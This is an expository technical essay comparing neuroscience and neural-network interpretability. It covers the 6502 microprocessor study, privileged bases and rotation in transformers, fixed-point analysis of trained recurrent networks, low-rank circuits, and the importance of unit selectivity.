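Engineers understand the chip because they already know the concepts of digital logic. They know that a voltage counts as 0 or 1 despite small fluctuations, and that a processor will have registers, a decoder and an adder. James and colleagues also started with some knowledge, since programmers already knew the chip's instructions, though not the physical components that carried them out. Lazebnik made the same observation about radios, where engineers can pick out an amplifier in the diagram of a device they have never seen. Jonas and Kording say they could have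 searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

Concepts such as the adder help only if the system uses them. A search for digital adders would succeed in the 6502, whose designers used digital logic, but would fail in the small transformer that adds by combining angles.

### The study as an argument about artificial networks

Some writers now use the study as evidence about AI. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that interpretability repeats the neuroscientists' mistake by mapping correlations in systems whose parts have no specified roles. Seol proposes building networks from different modules whose functions people decide before training. Seol also argues that if the 6502 is hard to interpret even with complete knowledge of it, interpreting the language model GPT-3 must be hopeless, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, tens of millions of times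 the number of transistors in the chip.

But the 6502 can be interpreted, since engineers understand it thoroughly. A particular set of methods failed when applied to three games without the relevant concepts. Seol also counts activation patching among the methods that only map correlations, but it is an intervention. A researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input and observes how the output changes. Jonas and Kording tested nothing like this, as the only intervention in their study was the lesion.

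The blogger vigji draws almost the opposite lesson. Researchers who apply similar methods to language models find many more interpretable patterns than Jonas and Kording found in the chip, and can often use them to steer the model's behaviour. Vigji attributes this to gradual training, which adjusts every part of a network according to how well the whole performs, much as learning does in a brain. Even so, vigji doubts that anyone has explained a brain or a language model as crisply as engineers can explain a processor. Language models and the chip also differ in size, in the tasks people set them and in how researchers judge success, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

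Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the 6502 with newer methods or with AI agents. The closest work is *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries. Six of its problems concern the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons and their connections biologists have mapped. The agent works with a simulation of the worm's neurons and muscles. It can inspect the wiring, inject current into chosen neurons, remove connections, and change the strengths of synapses and the properties of cells. It can therefore run the kind of stimulation experiments that Jonas and Kording left out, and use the results of each to choose the next.

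Researchers could easily give an agent the same freedom with the 6502, but the result might mean little because descriptions of the chip are widely available online, and an agent trained on them could label the adder from memory. A fair test would need a processor that no one had written about, preferably one that does arithmetic in an unfamiliar way.

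## What differs between studying a brain and studying an artificial network

Many interpretability researchers think they have an easier job than neuroscientists. Chris Olah, who studies networks at Anthropic, gave six reasons in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021):

1. Investigators can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to exactly the same units later.
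2. They can read the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists struggle to get even a wiring diagram.
3. Some networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct units to study.
4. Investigators can construct an input from scratch to activate a chosen unit.
5. They can silence units, set them to any value or edit single weights.
6. Everyone can work on the same network.

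Another advantage is that people choose the training objective. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit. They think that nothing about the process is hidden, so the main obstacle to a theory is complexity.

The 6502 microprocessor also offered complete access, identical copies and a documented purpose, yet the standard analyses did not lead Jonas and Kording to the engineers' description of it. Researchers still have to think of an explanation themselves, although full access makes it easy to test.

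Constructing inputs helps identify what a unit in an artificial network detects. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, an ear or the texture of fur. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If a complete head emerges, the unit probably detects heads, and if only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes. Measuring a tuning curve requires the experimenter to guess the right variable in advance, but feature visualization does not. The result depends partly on the constraints that keep the image from degenerating into noise. The method is also harder to use on language models, because words can't change gradually as pixels can.

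Researchers can replace part of an artificial network with a circuit built from a theory of it, which nobody can do with a monkey's visual cortex. This tests the theory more strictly than a lesion does. According to Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote a large part of an image network by hand and spliced it into the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that the handmade circuit for detecting curves reproduced the main findings from the trained one.

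Laboratories can check each other's work on identical copies of a network, but a finding about one network may not hold for another trained from a different random start. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studied transformers of up to 70 million parameters, proposes that such networks compute the same function with their internal activity rotated relative to each other. It had less success matching the networks' weights, because different weights can produce the same activity. Simon and colleagues caution that how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used.

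Of the advantages that studying an artificial network has over studying a brain, knowing the training objective helps least. The small transformer that adds by combining angles had an objective that was easy to state, but knowing it did not reveal the algorithm.

### Rotating a layer

Before using any of these tools, an investigator has to decide what to examine. The single unit is an arbitrary choice in some layers, even though it is the obvious one.

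Suppose two units have activations $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$, where $a$ and $b$ are two properties of the input. With no activation function in between, the next layer computes $3h_1 + h_2$. Now rotate the activity by 45 degrees, so that the two units become

$$h_1' = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

and change the next layer's weights to $\sqrt 2$ and $2\sqrt 2$. Its output is

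$$\sqrt 2\,h_1' + 2\sqrt 2\,h_2' = (h_1 - h_2) + 2(h_1 + h_2) = 3h_1 + h_2,$$

exactly as before. In the first version, each unit follows one property. In the second, both units respond to both properties. An investigator could report specialised units in one network and mixed selectivity in the other, although the two always give the same output.

The same trick works for any number of units. If $h$ is the layer's activity, $V$ the next layer's weights and $R$ a rotation, then replacing $h$ by $Rh$ and $V$ by $VR^{\mathsf T}$ leaves the next layer's input unchanged, because $VR^{\mathsf T}Rh = Vh$.

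A direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, survives this rotation better than a single unit does. Property $a$ still has a direction in the rotated layer, though that direction now involves both units equally. But population methods can also give different results for networks that compute the same function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that any invertible transformation of the layer preserves the network's function if the next weights undo it. For example, one could multiply $h_1$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by similar amounts, the first principal component will then lie along $h_1$.

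An activation function applied to each unit separately removes most of this freedom. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Let $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The original units have values 0 and 1, which ReLU does not change, and the output is 1. The rotated units have values −0.71 and 0.71. ReLU sets the first to zero, and the output becomes 2. The rotation has changed the function, so the individual units now matter. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. One can still reorder the units, or scale a ReLU unit up and its outgoing weights down, without changing the output.

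A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a unit represents, but the answer may not be simple. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activation functions to a processor that operates on bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte but does not force them to. Units in language models often do not represent one thing each. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a blog post, cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 units of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half the variance. Some of the others may have failed because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern or because the explanations had to be short. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of a language model's units respond to a single concept, depending on the model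 and the criterion.

The 6502 microprocessor also has a privileged basis, since each transistor switches according to the voltage on its own gate. But the tuning of individual transistors to pixel brightness was still misleading.

### Two kinds of coordinate in a transformer

A transformer contains both kinds of layer. The units in its MLP steps have activation functions, but the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to, has none. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could therefore rotate the stream and all the matrices that touch it without changing the model's behaviour. The model also rescales the stream before each step, and *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, a common form of rescaling, is compatible with rotation. Other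 common components, including biases and the older LayerNorm, can tie the stream to particular coordinates.

In real models, some coordinates in the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, although on this reasoning the 500th number should be no more special than any random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. The outliers persisted when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. When they randomly rotated that trained model, its performance barely changed. Since the trained network works without its special coordinates, something in training must have produced them.

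They suspected that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special. Later evidence supports them. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent had no special coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, made copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside its attention heads. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam, the products of weights that determine attention differed by 56%.

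The choice of training algorithm may therefore affect what investigators find in single coordinates. According to Singh's analysis, the updates made by Muon, a newer algorithm, rotate along with the coordinates. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the developers of the large model Kimi K2 trained it with a variant of Muon. Developers usually still train some of the weights with Adam, so such a model may retain some preferred coordinates.

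### Do neurons have a privileged basis?

Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few biological facts prevent a brain's activity from being rotated freely. Without these constraints, recording a single neuron would be as arbitrary as reading one coordinate of a linear layer. Spikes and strong synapses use energy, which fixes the scale of activity. Firing rates can't be negative, which rules out most rotations. Neurons also aren't interchangeable, because long axons require more resources and neurons come in different genetic types.

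They illustrate the second point with two neurons that encode two independent variables. We can put numbers on it. Let $a$ and $b$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and take the average squared firing rate as the energy cost. If each neuron encodes one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to stay above zero, and the total cost is

$$2\left(\tfrac13 + 1^2\right) \approx 2.7.$$

If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the rates vary just as much on average, but the extremes are further out. Each neuron needs a baseline of $\sqrt 2$, and the cost rises to

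$$2\left(\tfrac13 + 2\right) \approx 4.7.$$

Separate neurons for separate variables therefore require less energy. This advantage depends on the extremes of $a$ and $b$ occurring together. If they never did, the mixed code would need lower baselines and could require less energy. Whittington and Dorrell use this dependence to explain why grid cells sometimes distort their patterns near rewards.

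They go on to claim that tuning shaped by such costs can reveal the algorithm. Their example, from Jarvis and colleagues (2025), is the exclusive-or problem with a third input that gives away the answer, with a value of $\Delta$ for one answer and $-\Delta$ for the other. A small ReLU network can use the third input, which takes two kinds of hidden unit, or devote one kind of unit to each of the four cases. Measuring cost by the sum of squared weights, Whittington and Dorrell calculate

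$$\text{cost}_{\text{two kinds}} = \frac{4}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{cost}_{\text{four kinds}} = \frac{8}{\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2}}.$$

The costs are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. With a weaker hint, the four-case solution has a lower cost, and with a stronger one, the network should use the hint. The units' tuning could show which solution the network had found.

The example is persuasive about tuning but less so about energy, because Jarvis and colleagues had derived the same switching point from how fast each solution is learned, without any penalty on energy use. The investigator also already knows both candidate algorithms at the start, as with the two adders.

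Most of the biological examples are celebrated successes. Recordings from dopamine neurons suggested that the brain learns from the difference between expected and received reward. Differences between neurons with D1 and D2 dopamine receptors suggested separate pathways for starting and withholding actions. Grid cells and place cells, which fire at particular locations, can look alike after PCA, but their single-cell tuning is clearly different and led to different theories of what they do. Whittington and Dorrell admit that this comparison is a little unfair, because other population analyses would separate the two.

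Whittington and Dorrell's energy argument favours specialised neurons when variables are independent, which is harder to reconcile with the continuum of mixed responses that Posani and colleagues found in most of the mouse cortex. The task's variables may not have been independent enough, but someone would have to show this. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated" and say it rests mainly on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often do not know what algorithm the brain uses or even what task it is solving.

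The argument also applies only partly to language models. MLP units have activation functions, but in many current models these allow negative values, and the residual stream has no lower limit.

### Where networks are harder

Reusing weights made Olah's image network small enough to study unit by unit. It had about 1,000 distinct units for early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. Language models reuse weights across positions in a text but are still enormous. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters. Brains are larger and more complicated still, but many of the best explanations in neuroscience are of small circuits such as the crab's.

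The number of possible inputs is a bigger problem. The two adders had 256 possible sums, and we could test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Olah argues that programmers face the same difficulty with software and overcome it by understanding the code, which is far shorter than a list of everything the program might do. This approach works for a network only if investigators can divide its activity into meaningful variables, as programmers divide memory.

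Neuroscientists get some of that division from biology. They can identify a cell type by the genes it expresses, switch only those cells on or off, and find the same type in another animal. Units in a layer of an artificial network have no such labels. They begin with different random weights and are otherwise interchangeable, so unit 447 in one network has no particular counterpart in a retrained one. Their order within the layer is also arbitrary, whereas neighbouring neurons in MT prefer similar directions, which is why Newsome's stimulation there worked. Investigators can compensate by choosing any set of units, but they first need to know which ones belong together. Mineault and colleagues add that conventional networks have no true inheritance or developmental constraints, so they offer no ready equivalent to the comparisons between species that help neuroscientists decide what matters.

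Finally, people want explanations of language models to cover much more behaviour than explanations of brains. Newsome's account of MT's role in judging motion succeeded even though it left out nearly everything else a monkey does. A language model may translate, write software and give medical advice with the same weights. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers and users were still discovering abilities in large models years after training, so nobody has a full list of the abilities to be explained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current explanations typically cover only a narrow set of capabilities, prompts or units.

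Investigators can narrow the problem by giving a model only one kind of prompt or by training a small network on a single task. Neuroscientists lack this kind of control. But a part that seems dedicated to one task may also serve others that nobody tested, like the "Donkey Kong transistors". Ablation can also miss a part's role, because other parts of the network may compensate for its removal.

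## Trained recurrent networks, where units and population dynamics can both be inspected

Neuroscientists often train an artificial recurrent network on the same task that a monkey performs, because they can check a description of the joint activity of its units against the weights that produce it. Training specifies only the output, so the network may use a mechanism that nobody had proposed.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic note in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) that researchers had worked out only in very specific cases how connections produce computations. Lindsay points out in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that finding a mechanism in a model is only indirect evidence for the same mechanism in a brain.

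### Fixed-point analysis

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to work out what a trained recurrent network is doing. Each unit has an activation $x_i$ and a firing rate $r_i = \tanh(x_i)$, and the activations change by the rule

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_k B_{ik}\,u_k,$$

where $J$ holds the recurrent weights and $B$ the weights of the inputs $u$. Call the right-hand side $F(x)$. It is nonlinear, so the network can behave very differently in different parts of its state space. But near a fixed point, a state where $F(x) = 0$ and the activity stands still, the rule is almost linear and therefore easy to analyse. The method has four steps:

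1. Run the network on its task and save many of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each saved state, adjust $x$ to make $q(x) = \tfrac12|F(x)|^2$ as small as possible. At a fixed point $q$ is zero. If it is merely tiny, the state is a slow point, where the activity hardly moves during a trial.
3. At each point found, compute how a small displacement changes. The matrix for this has entries $J_{ij}\,r'_j$, where $r'_j$ is the slope of unit $j$'s activation function, with 1 subtracted along the diagonal.
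4. Find the eigenvalues of that matrix. A displacement shrinks along directions whose eigenvalue has a negative real part, grows if the real part is positive and persists if the eigenvalue is near zero. An imaginary part makes the activity rotate.

Running the network forwards would reveal only the stable points, because activity moves away from the others. Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with two variables:

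$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \tfrac12 x_1 - x_2.$$

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle, which activity approaches along one direction and leaves along another. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are stable. Almost any state near the origin ends up at one of the two stable points, and the saddle lies on the boundary between them.

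Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs sets the matching output, which has to hold that value until the next pulse on the same input. Their method found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious role. To check that the saddles were involved in switching between memories, they gradually strengthened a pulse. The activity passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the new memory.

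Fixed points can be informative even when activity stays far from them. In a network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, the activity circled a fixed point, and the imaginary part of that point's eigenvalues closely matched the frequency. Another network had to average the last two pulses it received, which requires remembering two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak reproduced this network's responses with fairly small errors by replacing it with a set of linear systems, one for each slow point.

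They deliberately chose simple tasks, and said it was not yet known whether the method would work on higher-dimensional ones. They also searched for fixed points with the input switched off or held constant, so the method is less suited to a network whose input keeps changing.

### Choosing by colour or by motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, used the method to study how an animal ignores irrelevant evidence. Two monkeys watched moving dots, some red and some green. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements. They made most of the recordings in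 separate sessions and combined them into one population.

Mante and colleagues found that single neurons responded to combinations of choice, motion, colour and context. They reduced the population's activity to 12 principal components and used regression to find a direction for each variable. During a trial, the activity moved gradually along the choice direction, while the motion and colour evidence also shifted it along the motion and colour directions.

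The recordings did not fit the common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the activity further than medium-strength relevant motion did, yet only the relevant motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. The directions for choice and motion also stayed nearly the same in both contexts, which counted against theories in which context rotates one of them. The results for motion held in both monkeys, but the results for colour were clear in only one, because the other monkey's response to colour closely resembled its response to a choice.

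Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. Its activity reproduced the main features of the recordings, although the sideways push lasted throughout the stimulus in the network but faded earlier in the monkeys.

Fixed-point analysis showed that, in each context, the network's fixed points formed a line along the choice direction. Activity on such a line, called a line attractor, stays in place until input moves it, so the network can add up evidence by moving its activity along the line. It is harder to explain why only the relevant evidence produces lasting movement.

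Three variables are enough to show the answer. Let $c$ be the position along the line, and let $m$ and $k$ be the displacements caused by motion and colour. In the motion context, suppose

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = m - k, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -m, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = -k.$$

A pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). As $m$ decays, it raises $c$ from 1 to 2. A pulse of colour moves the state to (1, 0, 1), and as $k$ decays, it lowers $c$ back to 0. Both pulses at first move the state equally far along the line, but only the motion pulse has a lasting effect. In the colour context, the signs of $m$ and $k$ in the first equation are reversed, so only the colour pulse has a lasting effect.

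The quantity $c + m - k$ never changes, so it determines the final position. It is the dot product of the state with the vector $s = (1, 1, -1)$, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In general, a pulse $b$ moves the network a lasting distance $s \cdot b$ along the line. The line points along a right eigenvector of the linearised dynamics with an eigenvalue near zero, and $s$ is the matching left eigenvector. In the trained network, $s$ was always perpendicular to the irrelevant input.

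This explains the network well, since Mante and colleagues could follow its response to each pulse. The evidence that monkeys do the same is weaker, because the recordings ruled out some alternatives but did not show the activity relaxing in this way after a pulse. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to monkey prefrontal recordings and found two that worked equally well, one in which context changed the recurrent dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs. A single line may also be too simple a description. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase in which evidence accumulated linearly, followed by a phase of rotation.

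The formula $s \cdot b$ shows how these alternatives are related. If context changes the selection vector by $\Delta s$ and the effective input by $\Delta b$, the lasting effect of a pulse changes by

$$\Delta(s \cdot b) = \bar s \cdot \Delta b + \Delta s \cdot \bar b,$$

where the bars mark averages over the two contexts. Any mixture of the two terms can solve the task. Pagan and colleagues (2025) divided the input term further, into a part that acts along the line immediately and a part that acts through the later relaxation. They trained many rats on a task of this kind and found that the rats differed substantially in the mixture they used, although all performed well. There may therefore be no single mechanism to find, even within one species.

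### When a few variables are enough

Fixed-point analysis shows the mechanism of one network at a time, but it doesn't explain in general which weights produce that mechanism. One clue comes from the three-bit network, in which Sussillo and Barak trained only the weights from the units to the three outputs. Those outputs fed back into the network, so training added only three patterns of connection to the existing random ones.

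The simplest case is a network with one such pattern and nothing else. Each unit $i$ has two numbers, $m_i$ and $n_i$, and the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{m_i n_j}{N}.$$

A matrix of this form has rank one. The recurrent input to unit $i$ is then

$$\sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(x_j) = m_i\left[\frac1N\sum_j n_j\,\phi(x_j)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. The bracket is the same for every unit, so the recurrent input always points along $m$. Activity in other directions receives no recurrent support and dies away, which leaves $x_i = \kappa m_i$ for a single number $\kappa$. Substituting this into the network's equation gives

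$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac1N\sum_j n_j\,\phi(\kappa m_j),$$

where $\tau$ is the units' time constant. Only $\kappa$ and fixed weights appear on the right, so the description is closed. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, derive the same result for $R$ patterns, which give $R$ variables, plus one more for each pattern of outside input. It holds for a network of any size, under these conditions:

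- The connectivity has exactly this form. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also included random connections, which send activity in other directions.
- All units have the same time constant. Otherwise they respond to the shared signal at different speeds, and one number can't describe them all.
- Outside inputs arrive in known patterns, and the description includes them.
- Any earlier activity in other directions has died away. Until then it still changes the firing rates, and so affects $\kappa$.

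For example, let every $m_i$ be 1 or −1, let $n_i = 2m_i$ and let $\phi$ be tanh. With $\tau = 1$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + 2\tanh\kappa.$$

The equation for $\kappa$ has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones at about 1.92 and −1.92, so the network stores one bit. Silencing one of 1,000 units lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1.998, which makes almost no difference. The memory survives until half the units are gone, when the coefficient reaches 1. Lesioning units one at a time would therefore reveal none that the memory depends on, while the equation explains both the memory and its robustness.

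The equation still depends on how $m_i$ and $n_i$ are distributed across the units. Beiran and colleagues studied large networks in which these numbers are drawn from Gaussian distributions. If all the units form one group with a single distribution, the network can have at most two stable fixed points, however many patterns its connections contain. With enough groups, a network with $R$ patterns can approximate practically any dynamics in $R$ variables.

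Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) tested when trained networks need such groups. Networks could perform various tasks with only one group, sometimes by using more dimensions. Tasks in which the same input required different responses, such as choosing by colour on some trials and by motion on others, needed several groups.

Context acts through the units' gain, which is the slope of the activation function at their current activity. In a single group centred on zero, context scales the effects of motion and colour by the same average gain, so their ratio never changes. If there are two groups, one passing on motion and the other colour, a context signal could drive the colour group onto the flat part of its activation function, cutting its gain to 0.1 while leaving the motion group's gain at 0.9. Motion would then have nine times the effect of colour.

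This can be compatible with the recordings of Mante and colleagues, in which the neurons' responses formed a continuum, because groups can overlap. Two groups may have the same average connections and differ only in how their connections vary together, in which case their responses need not form separate clusters.

Low-rank networks also help to separate the two ways of selecting evidence. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, found that a rank-one network can select only by changing its effective inputs, and that changing the selection vector requires additional patterns of connection. The distinction depends partly on which variables one uses. Suppose context changes a unit's gain $g$, an input $b$ changes the unit's firing rate by $gb$, and the network weights that change by $n$.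 If we track firing rates, context changes the input, $gb$, but not the selection vector, $n$, whereas if we track activations, the same network has a constant input, $b$, and a selection vector, $ng$, that changes with context.

### Do networks trained on one task agree?

We could learn little about a brain from a trained network if every network solved a task in its own way. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, generating sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy signals depending on context. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), with 30 random starts for each.

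They first compared the networks' geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could align two networks' responses to the same inputs. Networks with the same architecture or activation function were more alike than others. In the context task, untrained networks could resemble trained ones more closely than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. A good match between a model's geometry and a brain's may therefore be weak evidence that the two compute in the same way.

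They then compared the fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they graphed which fixed points led to which others in each network, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. In the sine task, the activity of nearly all networks circled a single fixed point for each frequency. In the context task, all the architectures used approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of fixed points differed between activation functions, and the more elaborate architectures spread the accumulated evidence over many directions where the simplest used one.

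Some of this agreement follows from the tasks. A network that holds three bits indefinitely needs eight persistent states, so finding eight stable points in every network is unsurprising. The shared routes between those points are more informative. The comparison also required networks to have the same number of fixed points. In the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks that didn't meet this requirement, which were fewer than 10% of the total.

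Networks trained on different examples can also have different fixed points while sharing part of a mechanism. Mante and colleagues trained one of their networks only on strong evidence without noise, so the task did not require adding up evidence for long. This network had a saddle in place of the line attractor, but it selected the relevant input in the same way as the original.

### Recovering a mechanism from part of a circuit

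Neuroscientists also fit recurrent networks to recordings and then look for fixed points in the fitted model. This is riskier than analysing a network trained on a task, because the recording leaves out most of the circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the practice on artificial circuits whose mechanism they knew.

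They built two circuits that add up a signal over time, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. The chain remembers a signal by passing it from one pattern of activity to the next and has no persistent state. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both contained a line attractor, even though the chain has none. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, far above the factor of two that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of a line attractor.

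A chain of a few units can't hold a signal for long, so a small model can produce a long memory only if some of its activity sustains itself. Qian and colleagues proved a version of this for a long chain driven by noise, in which the experimenter records a fixed number of neighbouring units. The first recorded unit gets its slowly changing input from units outside the recording. In the fitted model, self-excitation of the recorded unit takes the place of this input. As the chain grows, the model approaches a line attractor, and recording for longer does not prevent this.

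If a circuit's connections are symmetric, so that any two units affect each other equally, a line attractor in the circuit appears as one in the model, and the model does not overestimate how long activity lasts. But an experimenter would have to know about the symmetry in advance. In nonlinear low-rank networks, partial recording could give the model stable fixed points and cycles that the circuit did not have. Qian and colleagues recommend testing a proposed attractor by perturbing the activity directly.

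Another remedy is to make the model state how its variables influence one another, and then test those influences. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small circuit whose nodes stand for task variables such as context, motion and choice. Each node $i$ corresponds to a pattern $q_i$ across the units of the large network. If the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the large network's weights $W$ imply a connection from node $j$ to node $i$ of roughly

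$$w_{ij} = q_i^{\mathsf T} W q_j.$$

To weaken that connection by $\delta$, a researcher can subtract $\delta\,q_i q_j^{\mathsf T}$ from $W$. This changes many weights slightly, in a pattern that nobody would find by lesioning units one at a time.

Langdon and Engel applied the method to recurrent networks trained on a context-dependent choice. In the circuit they recovered, the context nodes inhibited the response to irrelevant evidence. When they altered the large network's connections in the corresponding patterns, its behaviour changed as expected from the small circuit, which is a much stronger test than reproducing the activity. They also reported similar suppression in monkey prefrontal cortex, though nobody has made the equivalent changes to a monkey's connections. The suppression seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible, since a direction found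 by regression can show a strong response to motion even if little of that response influences the choice.

For a few small brains, researchers can now build model networks from measured wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built one using the measured connections among 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. They did not know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they set these by training the network to detect motion. The activity of its units agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Each unit corresponds to an identified cell type, so experimenters can check the model's parts as well as its output.

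The success in the fly may depend on a well-chosen task and a particular kind of circuit. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied simulated recurrent networks with identical synaptic weights but different unit properties. As in the crab's stomach circuit, the wiring often left the dynamics largely undetermined. But when they also trained the model to match recordings from a small subset of neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. Qian and colleagues' models, which had no wiring diagram to constrain them, had come out wrong when based on a small recording.

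## Single units, directions and curved representations in deep networks

Interpretability researchers first studied deep networks much as Hubel and Wiesel studied the cat's cortex, by finding out what made each unit respond. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that many units in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, detect recognisable features such as curves or dogs' heads. They also argued that the weights show how the network builds one detector from others. One car detector, for example, takes input from window and wheel detectors. Windows excite it at the top of its receptive field and inhibit it at the bottom, and wheels do the reverse. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar scheme for simple cells, but they had to guess at the connections, which Olah and colleagues could read from the weights.

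Some units resembled the concept cells in the human temporal lobe. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found a unit that fired for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. CLIP's mixing of words and pictures also led it to make a mistake that people don't make, classifying an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

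Other units fitted no single description. One in InceptionV1 responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* called such units polysemantic. They resemble neurons with mixed selectivity, except that the things they respond to often seem unrelated.

### Does a selective unit matter?

A unit can detect something clearly without the network relying on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image networks, using a selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

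$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the image class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for its top class and 1 for the rest scores 0.8. They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

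In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining networks through their most selective units might be misleading. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) raised the question of what does predict a unit's importance if selectivity does not.

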